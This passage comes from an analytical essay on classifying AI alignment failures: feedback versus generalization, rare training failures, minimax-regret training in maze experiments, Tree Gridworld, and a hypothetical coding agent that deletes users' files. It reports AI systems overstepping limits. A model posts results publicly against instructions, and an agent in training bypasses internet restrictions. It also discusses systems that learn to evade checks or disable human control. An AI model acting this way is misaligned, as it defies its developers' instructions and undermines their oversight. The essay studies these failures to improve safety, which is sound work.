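If a failure never occurred in training, all million rewards may have been correct, so Shah's scheme counts it as a generalization failure. A rule that requires a change of conditions would exclude it. Shah starts from the common distinction between failures on the training distribution and failures outside it, but his scheme sorts them by the feedback on the actual training data. An unsampled failure is outside that data but still inside the distribution. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) argues that dividing situations into those inside and outside the distribution is too broad, and that their distance from the training data also matters. A deletion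 in an ordinary repository is about as close to the data as a new failure can be.

The table applies the three divisions to the deletions, using Shah's lenient standard for good feedback and Dewey's shorter version.

| History of the deletions | Feedback or generalization? (Shah) | Unnoticed badness or unfamiliar situation? | Wrong act rewarded, or right act for wrong reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
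| Seen and rewarded | Feedback | Neither | Wrong act rewarded |
| Seen and penalized | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Unnoticed and rewarded | Feedback | Unnoticed badness | Wrong act rewarded |
| Unnoticed, but penalized by an automatic check | Neither | Unnoticed badness | Neither |
| Unsampled | Generalization | Neither | Possibly right acts for wrong reasons |

### Faults that survive their penalties

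Penalized deletions are the hardest to classify. The feedback on them was good, and the agent isn't generalizing badly to anything new, because it deletes files in ordinary tasks just as it did in training. A commenter asked Shah about an extreme case, in which every input after release is identical to one from training and the feedback was always good. Shah replied that his scheme would still classify the failure, though under a misleading name, and that he didn't expect the case to come up. A weaker version can easily come up, because language models usually choose their output partly at random. An agent can do a task properly 19 times and delete files on the 20th, all on the same input.

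Rare faults are especially likely to survive training, as the update rule above shows. Suppose that in each episode the agent deletes files with a small probability $p$, and that a deletion gets a reward of $-c$ while everything else gets 0. Each penalized deletion multiplies the odds of deleting by about $e^{-\alpha c}$. Halving the rate always takes the same number of penalized deletions, but each halving takes twice as many episodes as the one before because deletions happen half as often.

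If every 1,000 penalized deletions halve the rate of deletions, reducing it from 1 in 20 episodes to 1 in 40 takes about 29,000 episodes. Reducing it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 takes about 144 million, but the whole training run has 1 million. Real training is more complicated because feedback on one behaviour also affects others, but a fault this rare can persist even when the feedback is perfect, because it is almost never penalized.

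A fault that appeared in 1 task out of 20 received 50,000 penalties, so something else must have sustained it. Perhaps the agent also earned rewards for deleting files that were unneeded, and those rewards strengthened the same tendency. Or the penalty came at the end of a long episode and the algorithm lowered the probability of the wrong step. Byrnes lists this problem, bad credit assignment, among the obstacles to inner alignment in *The technical alignment problem*, part of his series on brain-like AI. Ngo raises a more worrying possibility for systems that keep learning after release, which is that a penalty may only teach a system that people tend to catch this sort of misbehaviour, and leave its goal unchanged. The agent would then delete fewer files where it expected a check and keep deleting them elsewhere.

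An older analysis has room for such failures. John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, defines the best policy in training as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average is over the training distribution. If training produces a harmful policy, then either that policy is $\pi^*$ and the objective itself is at fault, or a better-scoring policy existed and training failed to find it. After a long argument with critics about definitions, Wentworth restated his claim: a good objective, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. Penalized deletions can meet the first two conditions and still violate the third.

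Wentworth illustrates this with evolution. Birth control lowers reproduction today, but it wasn't available to the early humans on whom natural selection acted. Masturbation was available to them and presumably reduced their reproductive success slightly, but not enough for evolution to eliminate it quickly. In that respect it resembles a failure that training penalizes only weakly.

*A misalignment taxonomy* (2026) uses the term "underfit misalignment" for systems that don't follow their objective even on the training distribution, perhaps because the fault is too subtle to catch or the laboratory is too careless to check. It suggests a larger model and more training as remedies. A commenter proposed a separate class, "optimization failure", in which the examples are good and the reward is well specified, but the process that adjusts the parameters introduces a strong bias towards misaligned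 behaviour. The taxonomy's author replied that they preferred to put this under "perfect-correlate misalignment", in which a system adopts a goal that matched the objective throughout training.

The reply doesn't work for penalized deletions, because a tendency that was penalized 50,000 times conflicted with the objective during training. Separating underfitting from optimization failure is also useful in practice. More training should gradually reduce a fault caused by underfitting, as in the calculation above, but a bias in the training process itself could persist however long training continued.

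None of these proposals relies on a measured case. The closest is the experiment in which Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a few training levels. An agent that ran past such a coin and never came back correctly received no reward. This feedback did not remove the tendency to run past the coin, but the test conditions also differed from those in training.

### How much bad feedback is enough?

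Real feedback usually mixes good and bad, and Shah concedes that his scheme doesn't specify how much bad feedback makes something a feedback failure. Counting the mistakes can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent earns 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 when it fails. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time, so they earn 0.6 on average. Deleting files always makes the tests pass, but the agent earns −1 if an automatic checker catches the deletion. If the checker catches 30% of deletions, a deletion earns 0.4 on average. An agent that deleted files 50,000 times would get full reward about 35,000 times, yet training would still favour honest attempts. If the checker caught only 10%, a deletion would earn 0.8 on average and training would favour deleting.

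A defender of the scheme could therefore ask which behaviour the feedback favoured on average. This works for common faults, but for a rare one the average depends partly on luck. If the agent deletes files only ten times, a checker that catches 30% of deletions has about a 15% chance of catching at most one of the ten. The feedback on those ten deletions would then favour deleting, although the checker discourages it in the long run.

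Ngo refines this by looking for the main cause of the failure, which could be incorrect rewards or inductive biases (the factors other than reward that shape how a system generalizes). Both contribute to everything a system does, so he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect, and the inductive biases were at fault if the misbehaviour would have survived most changes to the rewards. He expects incorrect rewards to be the main cause more often when the new environment resembles the training environment.

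The unnoticed deletions could be an exception. Suppose the agent was rewarded for each of its ten deletions, and that rewards and penalties are equally strong. If 1,000 penalties halve the deletion rate, then penalizing all ten deletions instead would have lowered the final rate by only 1 or 2%. Something other than those rewards was therefore the main cause of the failure, even though the feedback was wrong every time and the conditions never changed.

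Shah considers this an improvement but finds it hard to make precise, because failures often have no single root cause. Emergent misalignment is an example. In the experiment that gave it the name, which *Four LLM loss functions* cites, researchers fine-tuned language models on insecure code, and the models then displayed a range of human vices in conversations unrelated to code. The failure required both bad training data and a strange generalization from that data to other subjects.

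*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes settling such cases by convention. Developers would define which problems the reward function must cover and which the training process should handle without explicit specification. It seems unreasonable to require a narrow system's reward function to rule out kidnapping, but doing so is within the scope of a general-purpose AI's reward function. By the same reasoning, a programming agent's reward function should cover deleting users' files. Developers could use such a convention to assign responsibility for preventing the deletions, but not to predict whether a corrected reward would have stopped them.

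Shah himself advises against sorting arbitrary failures this way. He accepts that some are clear, such as CoinRun and CoastRunners. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points by going in circles and never finished the race, which is plainly specification gaming. For the many unclear cases, he would instead use the distinction to plan developers' work. He says developers should decide what good feedback is, build a process to provide it, then look for new situations in which the system would act badly and fix those problems, for example by adding the situations to training. He would also drop the labels "outer" and "inner" and talk directly about the quality of the feedback and the distribution of the data.

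## The case for counting rare training failures

Adding the missing situations to training doesn't always fix the problem. A system can encounter them in training, get less reward whenever it handles them badly, and still end up with the wrong goal, because they were too rare to affect its average score much. If they become common after release, the system will often fail in the same way it failed in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, counts this as goal misgeneralization. In its terms, the original CoinRun experiment is the extreme case, because the coin never moved during training and the share of such situations was therefore zero.

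### Levels that tell the two goals apart

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

Each maze is a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. If the cheese is in the corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so training on that level never discourages the mouse from pursuing the corner.

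A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than $C$. The definition requires only one such policy because policies that are equally good for the proxy goal can differ on the intended goal. For example, if walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that gets the cheese and one that avoids it. Training in that level might or might not correct a mouse that had learned to pursue the corner.

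The training distribution produces $C$-distinguishing levels with probability $\alpha$ and non-distinguishing levels otherwise. In deployment, the probability of a $C$-distinguishing level rises to $\beta$, where $0\le\alpha<\beta\le1$. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and does the most damage when $\beta$ is close to 1. It can occur when a rare kind of level becomes common, even if no new kind appears.

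### Why training can settle for the proxy goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training distribution. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the paper models it as producing some policy whose average return is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Its Theorem 1 is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal and does badly in deployment.

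The proof is short. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and consider a mouse that always pursues the corner, avoiding the cheese wherever it has the choice. In non-distinguishing levels the mouse loses nothing, by definition. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, and those levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the total. If $V$ is the average return in training and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

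$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\rm proxy})\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot0+\alpha\cdot1\;=\;\alpha.$$

When $\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon$, this mouse is close enough to the optimum for training to stop there. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $\beta$ is 1, the best policy earns 1 in every level, and the corner-seeking mouse earns 0 whenever the cheese is not in the corner. The mouse then averages 0.99 in training, which is just within the tolerance, and 0 in deployment. Over a million training levels, it would fail about 10,000 times.

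The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A mouse that pursues the cheese is also within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Which of the two policies training produces depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, which the theorem doesn't model.

A share above $\varepsilon$ isn't necessarily safe either. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ still at 0.01, a mouse can fail completely in up to a tenth of the distinguishing levels. If deployment uses the same mix of distinguishing levels but more often, their contribution to the mouse's loss grows by a factor of $\beta/\alpha$. With $\beta$ at 1, a training loss of 0.01 from these levels becomes a deployment loss of 0.1.

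The proof also doesn't require $\beta$ to be greater than $\alpha$. If the two are equal, training can still produce the corner-seeking mouse, which still fails in a share $\alpha$ of levels after release. So the change in frequency only determines how much harm the wrong goal does and plays no part in producing it.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

The paper's remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is its shortfall from the best possible return in that level:

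$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

In minimax regret training, a separate procedure called the adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. Ideally, this produces the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

By Theorem 2, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the value of $\beta$. This result depends on the agent being able to see everything relevant about its level. A single policy could then play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most $\varepsilon$.

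A mouse that ignores the cheese in 1% of mazes loses only 0.01 on average, but its regret in one of those mazes is close to 1, so it now falls far outside the same tolerance of 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of its level, because there may be no policy that does well in all the levels that look alike to it.

Selecting the levels with the lowest return works badly because the return is lowest of all in levels that nobody could solve. When the researchers tried it on the cheese mazes, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The mice did not learn to solve even the ordinary mazes. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because, in an impossible level, the mouse's return does not fall short of the best possible return.

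The guarantee does not require developers to know in advance what the proxy goal is or which levels would reveal it. It does assume access to those levels and a correct reward in them. The paper concedes that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. A wrong reward could make the method counterproductive. Suppose an automatic check rewards the coding agent for deleting files in some rare kind of repository. An agent that left the files alone would then earn less than the maximum reward, so the adversary would select those repositories and training would push the agent towards deleting files.

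### Rare levels in three mazes

The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse should go to the cheese, but the proxy goal is to go to the dish. Keys and Chests is a variant of the earlier task of that name, and its proxy goal rewards keys as well as opened chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on levels from the generator that had supplied the rare training levels, so $\beta$ was close to 1, though a few of these levels were unsolvable or did not separate the goals. Ordinary training used domain randomization, a standard method that draws fresh levels at random throughout training.

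| Maze | Usual training levels | Rare training levels and all test levels | Share of rare levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

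Below those shares, the agents' scores on the test levels fell. The agents still did well on the usual levels and still reached the corner or the dish in the test levels, so they had not simply become incompetent.

Even a 1% share of training gave these agents thousands of levels of contrary experience. Training in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, with 128 steps per sampled maze, or about 1.56 million mazes. At 1%, the mouse practised in roughly 15,600 mazes from the generator that puts the cheese anywhere, and still learned to seek the corner. Training in Keys and Chests lasted twice as long, so 1% was about 31,000 levels.

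These results also show that the failure was present during training. The rare training levels and the test levels came from the same generator, so by the end of training the agent must have been failing on the rare levels about as often as it later failed in the test. It failed despite correct feedback, since the mouse earned no reward for sitting in the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Training for longer helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, with distinguishing levels at a 0.1% share, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking mice as it continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because more training should bring the policy closer to the optimum, reducing $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still did not match the results that most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

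How the agent perceives the maze also mattered. In the main experiments, the network's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers marked the dish only once, ordinary training became fairly robust even with a small share of rare levels. The rewards and the share of rare levels were the same in both versions, so neither can fully explain the failure. The 1% threshold in the table also reflects a deliberate choice to favour the proxy, so it is weak evidence of how often rare training failures would lead to goal misgeneralization elsewhere.

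### Where regret-based training held

The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores 4,096 sampled levels, replaces low-regret levels as it finds higher-regret ones, and trains the agent on the stored levels. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall, so it can turn one useful level into many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

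Both adversaries estimate regret, which requires estimating the best possible return in each level. One estimator used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. The other used the true maximum, calculated in Keys and Chests by comparing 21,600 orders in which a mouse could collect the objects. Developers could seldom calculate the true maximum for a practical task, so the results that use it show what a better estimator might achieve.

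When 1% of the sampled levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, ordinary training failed, but every regret-based method succeeded. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The methods worked by increasing the proportion of distinguishing levels in the agent's training.

The results with the cruder estimator were mixed. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse with it than ordinary training did. If chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck, so its best past result can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then low in some levels where the true regret is high, and the adversary discards those levels.

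The researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze layout. Mice trained with more advanced methods or a higher share of distinguishing levels could find the cheese in more of these positions, but some still missed it in certain places. A mouse's goal in this setting can be wrong to different degrees, which makes it harder to say whether the wrong goal had already appeared in training.

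### Earlier experiments with imperfect proxies

Three years earlier, researchers had found agents that kept a proxy goal after training had given them evidence against it. In one case, Langosco and colleagues placed a few of the training coins in CoinRun randomly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a share of 2% as preventing goal misgeneralization there, which is slightly too strong, because higher shares improved the agents further. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between 0 and 2%, the range in which the mice later kept to their proxy goal most persistently.

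In another of their experiments, the cheese in a maze started out fixed in the upper right corner. The researchers then let it appear at random within a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps, so going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese. Surprisingly, the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, though its performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere improved as the region grew.

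Rarity can't be the whole explanation here, because once the region was more than a few squares wide, the cheese was usually somewhere other than the exact corner. A likely reason is that each mistake lost the agent little reward. An agent that headed for the corner would end up near the cheese in every training maze and might need only a short search to find it. Training limits a wrong goal through its total loss, which is the frequency of the distinguishing situations multiplied by the average loss in each. That total can be small because the situations are rare or because little is lost in each. Theorem 1 assumes the highest possible loss in each distinguishing level, so such levels can be more common than it implies without ruling out the proxy.

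In CoinRun, a similar change had a much larger effect. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. How much evidence against a proxy matters therefore depends on the task, and presumably on how easy each goal is to learn.

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, by contrast, the agent's own success changes the situation. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for hitting a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. A good player therefore collects shields while monsters remain, and apples once the monsters are gone.

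Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does nearly as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it could no longer use. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included enough time without monsters, almost eliminated the difference.

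Shah and colleagues point out that training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agent had earned points for eating apples but never for picking up a shield. This is weaker evidence than the mice had, because a shield was useful while monsters remained. The clearest evidence would have been a moment without monsters, and "almost always" suggests that such moments were rare but did occur. The agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million short episodes. If the monsters had disappeared early in only 1 in 100,000 episodes, the agent would still have experienced about 1,200 such episodes.

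### A change in frequency is still a change

A defender of the exclusion view can accept all of these results. Plaut requires distribution shift, and a change in how often familiar situations occur is enough to qualify. The cheese was in the corner in at least 99% of one mouse's training mazes and in hardly any of its test mazes. The minimax-regret paper calls the change from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift." Plaut also needs changes in frequency to count, since one of his examples is a face classifier whose training data overrepresented white faces.

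This reply is correct, though limited. None of the experiments shows misgeneralization without a change of conditions, and a definition that requires $\beta$ to be greater than $\alpha$ can't supply a counterexample. The paper's definition also excludes a failure that becomes visible only because a system handles more tasks in the same mix as before.

But the reply defends only the requirement that conditions change. Plaut also excludes any issue that had already appeared in training, and that clause conflicts with the experiments. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training produced one mouse with no distinguishing levels and another with a 0.001% share of them, and both sought the corner in the test. The second mouse would have met about 16 levels from the distinguishing generator among its 1.56 million, and the chance that it met none is less than one in a million. If it ignored the cheese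 in any of them, its later failures are not misgeneralization under Plaut's clause, while the same failures by the first mouse are.

At an even lower share, whether a failure counts as misgeneralization would depend on luck. If 1 level in a million came from the distinguishing generator, about a fifth of training runs of this length would include no such levels. Two developers could use the same program and settings, get mice that behave alike, and still have to classify their failures differently because only one run happened to include a level or two from that generator.

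The clause could survive if "manifested" meant that the failure was common enough in training to explain how often it occurs in deployment. This amounts to the comparison of rates described earlier, in which only the excess over the training rate counts as misgeneralization. If an agent fails only in distinguishing situations, and equally often in each of them before and after release, the excess makes up a share

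$$1-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

of its failures in deployment. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 1, that share is 99%. It is half if $\beta$ is only 0.02, and zero if the frequencies don't change. The measure barely moves when one distinguishing maze turns up in a million, so it avoids the problem of the two mice. But it replaces the clause, since a failure that occurred in training could then be almost entirely misgeneralization.

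### Does an earlier failure call for a different remedy?

The best remaining defence of the clause is that developers can use a failure that occurred in training. A regret-based method can find the situations where it occurred and make them more common, but an adversary that only stores and replays sampled levels can't find a kind of level that the training distribution never produces. The difference between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha>0$ is therefore real, and Plaut's own remedy is meant for situations that training leaves unclear.

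Yet the researchers also ran versions of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. When these edits were unrestricted, the adversary could fill its store with distinguishing levels even if the original training distribution had none, and the agents learned the intended goal. In practice, developers' ability to produce the situation and reward the right behaviour in it mattered more than whether the agent had already failed there, and the same treatment could work whether or not the failure had occurred before.

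A past failure also doesn't guarantee that developers can easily arrange more exposure. They have to recognise that the agent fell short, which requires a good estimate of how well it could have done. In Keys and Chests, the cruder estimator led ACCEL away from the levels it needed. The regret-based runs also took roughly twice as long on the same hardware. Ten unread transcripts of an agent deleting files help a developer only if something in the training process picks them out of a million.

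Changes in frequency also cause trouble for Plaut's preferred remedy, an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent has to recognise these situations one at a time, and it can't tell from a single maze that a once-rare kind has become common. The mouse that practised in roughly 15,600 mazes from the other generator might find a maze with the cheese in the middle familiar. A monitor that counted such mazes over many episodes could detect the change, but only if it recorded where the cheese was, and developers who don't yet know about the proxy goal may have no reason to record that.

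Counting rare training failures as misgeneralization has its own drawback, because it becomes unclear what counts as behaving well in training. Few people would say that an agent behaved well if it failed in one training level out of ten, yet in two of the three mazes the failure rate came close to that before ordinary training corrected the agent. Theorem 1 offers $\varepsilon$ as a threshold, but $\varepsilon$ describes how imprecise training is, and nobody can measure it for a real system in advance. To judge whether an agent did well enough in training, a developer still has to decide which failures users could tolerate and estimate how often the situations behind them will arise after release.

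## Where training ends when a system keeps learning

All of these definitions assume that training stops before deployment starts. The mouse practised in one set of mazes, stopped learning, and was then tested in another. A system that keeps learning during deployment has no such break, so anyone asking whether one of its failures "appeared in training" must first decide which part of its history was training.

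### Tree Gridworld

Shah and colleagues built a small example of such a system. In Tree Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for chopping trees. Chopped trees disappear, and new ones grow faster when more trees are left. If none are left, regrowth is very slow but never stops. The agent therefore earns the most over time by chopping less when trees are scarce.

The agent learns as it acts, and the grid never resets, so a forest it destroys stays destroyed until it grows back. In CoinRun, a mistake affects only the current level, because the next one starts afresh.

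At first the agent acts at random and rarely chops anything, so the grid usually has 10 trees. As the agent gets better at chopping, its reward rises and the number of trees falls. It keeps chopping even when only one to three trees remain, and it destroys the whole forest in most of the 256 copies of the grid it runs on. After a long period with almost no reward, it learns to leave the last few trees alone, and the forest recovers. By the end, the agent shows almost no preference for chopping with six trees or fewer, chops readily with seven or more, and usually keeps six to nine standing.

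Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, although it happens within one run. They treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Until just before the collapse, the agent was so unskilled that getting better at chopping always brought more reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. The collapse showed that it had learned a goal too close to the latter.

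Treating the agent's past experience as its training data works well for the first grid it clears of trees. One step later, though, that clearing is training data too. By the time the agent has cleared its hundredth grid, its training data includes many cleared grids and the lack of reward that followed. If Plaut's exclusion used this definition of training, clearing the first grid would count as misgeneralization but clearing the hundredth would not, because that failure had already appeared in training. This would be so even if the agent's behaviour had hardly changed. Shah and colleagues describe the whole period before the recovery as misgeneralization.

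### Choosing a moment

Shah later gave a general version of this approach. A commenter had asked whether good feedback and no distribution shift would rule out a catastrophe while a superintelligence was still in training. Shah answered that one can choose a moment and count every earlier input that updated the system as training data and every later input as test data. For a catastrophe, he would choose the moment the system starts to carry out its plan.

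His rule defines "training" precisely. It also separates training from evaluation, because a test that never updates the system adds nothing to the training data, even if developers run it halfway through. But if someone chooses the point that divides training from testing by looking at when the failure began, the failure always falls in testing. Whether it appeared in training then depends on whether the system had done the same thing before, in data it learned from. For the coding agent that deletes files in 1 task out of 20, this is true of every deletion except the first.

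That question is clear, but it doesn't support Plaut's inference from new misbehaviour to new conditions. The inference depends on developers having watched the system before they deployed it. Nobody makes a decision about the agent just before the forest collapses, so nobody has checked its good behaviour up to then.

A system that keeps learning can more easily fail on familiar inputs after good feedback, because an update made for one situation can change its behavior in another that it used to handle well. Shah conceded that his label is misleading for this kind of failure.

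The earlier comparison of failure rates assumed a system that had stopped learning. Without that assumption, let $q_1(s)$ and $q_2(s)$ be the frequencies of situation $s$ in an earlier and a later period, and let $p_1(F\mid s)$ and $p_2(F\mid s)$ be the system's probabilities of failing there. The failure rate changes by

$$\underbrace{\sum_s [q_2(s)-q_1(s)]\,p_1(F\mid s)}_{\text{change in situations}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q_2(s)\,[p_2(F\mid s)-p_1(F\mid s)]}_{\text{change in the system}}.$$

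In Tree Gridworld, the failure depended on both what the agent had learned and how few trees were left. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly versions of the agent from different points in the run were drawn to trees when a given number remained. With one to three trees left, the untrained agent acted at random, the agent from the time of the collapse clearly went for the trees, and the agent from the start of the recovery acted roughly at random again. The situation was the same each time, so scarcity alone can't explain the failure. But the agent's eagerness did no lasting damage while trees were plentiful, and they became scarce because the agent grew more skilled.

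### Ngo's objection

Ngo had raised the same problem for much more capable systems in his exchange with Dewey, who divided failures into bad behaviour that nobody recognised in training and situations that training never covered. Ngo asked him to imagine a model that stays in one environment but becomes more intelligent, until it realises that it could turn against its developers. He also gave the example of humans, who developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species in their ancestral environment, then used those skills and goals to change that environment. The distribution shifted as a result of the underlying problem, as it does on a tiny scale with the vanishing forest.

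Dewey replied that both cases fit his division. If a more capable model finds a new way to do harm, then either its evaluators can't recognise the harm, or training doesn't include the situations in which the model would do it. He thought it would be sloppy to rely on an earlier version having behaved well in the same situation, because there is no reason to expect a later version to behave the same way. He thought humans' circumstances had plainly changed. An overseer could have checked beforehand that they wouldn't hurt other species under any conditions, or kept them in a sandbox (a closed-off setting) where the broad conditions stayed the same.

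Ngo answered that on this definition, any catastrophic misbehaviour is a distribution shift problem, because the agent caused no catastrophes in training. He didn't deny that conditions change in the lead-up to a catastrophe, but he didn't think calling the problem distribution shift was an interesting way to describe what is going on. He compared it to saying that the main problem in making humans safe is that some of them now live in different places from where they evolved, though he admitted the analogy was unfair.

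"Any" is slightly too strong, because a catastrophe can build up from many small harms of a kind that also occurred in training, where evaluators failed to recognise them. Dewey's division covers such cases. But Ngo is right about a sudden catastrophe of a new kind. If the only evidence that conditions changed is that the catastrophe hadn't happened before, then "distribution shift" just restates that fact. The term explains something only if someone can name the condition that changed, so that developers can test the explanation by restoring it.

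Dewey's reply implies that developers should retest each new version of a model in the old situations, which is good advice. But he also concedes most of Ngo's point about causes. If yesterday's version behaved well in a situation and today's behaves badly in the same one, the difference comes from a change in the model. Developers who keep old versions can check this by running the old version in the new situations and the new version in the old ones. If the old version also fails in the new situations, training needs more variety. If only the new version fails, and it fails in the old situations too, more variety may not help, and the developers need to find out how the latest training changed the model.

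### When feedback comes too late

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo expects artificial general intelligence to keep receiving updates during deployment, and he suggests asking how easily those updates can change its goals. If a little feedback is enough, developers could have stopped a harmful tendency by giving better rewards during deployment, so he considers those rewards the main cause. If the goals resist feedback, he attributes the tendency to the rewards the system received when its goals were easier to change, or to a strong inductive bias.

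Ngo doesn't think anyone needs to draw an exact line between goals that take 10 updates to change and goals that take 100,000. For those who want one, he borrows a test from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, based on how quickly the system can cause a catastrophe. If it needs only a handful of steps, for instance because it can quickly disable human control over its training, even very good feedback will probably come too late.

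Shah and colleagues ran a version of Tree Gridworld with the lowest regrowth rate set to zero, so that a forest with no trees left could never grow back. The agent again drove the trees extinct, and this time it couldn't recover. In the original version, the agent learned from the collapse and improved. With no regrowth, it had no trees left to chop by the time it could learn from the collapse. In both versions, the failure occurred during training.

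### Two incidents at OpenAI

Two events at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raise the same questions outside a toy world. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. While staff were using it on a limited basis, it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. In one case, it published a result on a public website after OpenAI had told it to post results only to an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

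If use by a developer's own staff counts as deployment, most of this happened after training. (The public posting took place in an internal evaluation, which is neither training nor ordinary use.) On Plaut's view, it would be misgeneralization if the model had behaved well in training and the longer, more open-ended work contributed to the change. Under the minimax-regret definition, it would depend on whether the situations that led to trouble were more common in use than in training. Under Shah's scheme, it depends on whether training had ever rewarded the model for finishing a task by overstepping its limits. OpenAI doesn't say what the model did in training or what rewards it got, so none of the three gives a firm answer. The earlier tests can't replace that information, because evaluations built for shorter tasks can miss what a model does on long ones.

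Ngo's explanation has more direct support. Earlier models worked on the same benchmark and gave up on the public posting, so the task had not changed. OpenAI attributes the difference to the new model's persistence. But it writes that the earlier models "did not manage" to find a way past the restrictions, so some of them may have tried. If they did, they already had the tendency but lacked the ability to act on it successfully, and a developer looking only at outcomes would have missed it.

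OpenAI's response then moved the point where training ended. It turned incidents from deployment into tests and trained the model further before giving it back to staff, so any repeat would be a failure already seen and not fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI at thezvi, argued that the new measures mostly catch the model's attempts and don't remove its motivation to try. OpenAI reports that the extra training did make the model behave better in long sessions, so it did more than contain the problem. But when OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, it published only that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. That result doesn't show how often the model still attempted them.

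The other incident happened during training itself. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run on September 20 sent questions to a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it off the live internet. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and it continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

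OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Under Plaut's exclusion, the incident would not count as misgeneralization, and neither would the same behaviour if OpenAI had released the model and it had happened again. The minimax-regret definition can't classify the incident because it compares training with deployment, and this model was still in training.

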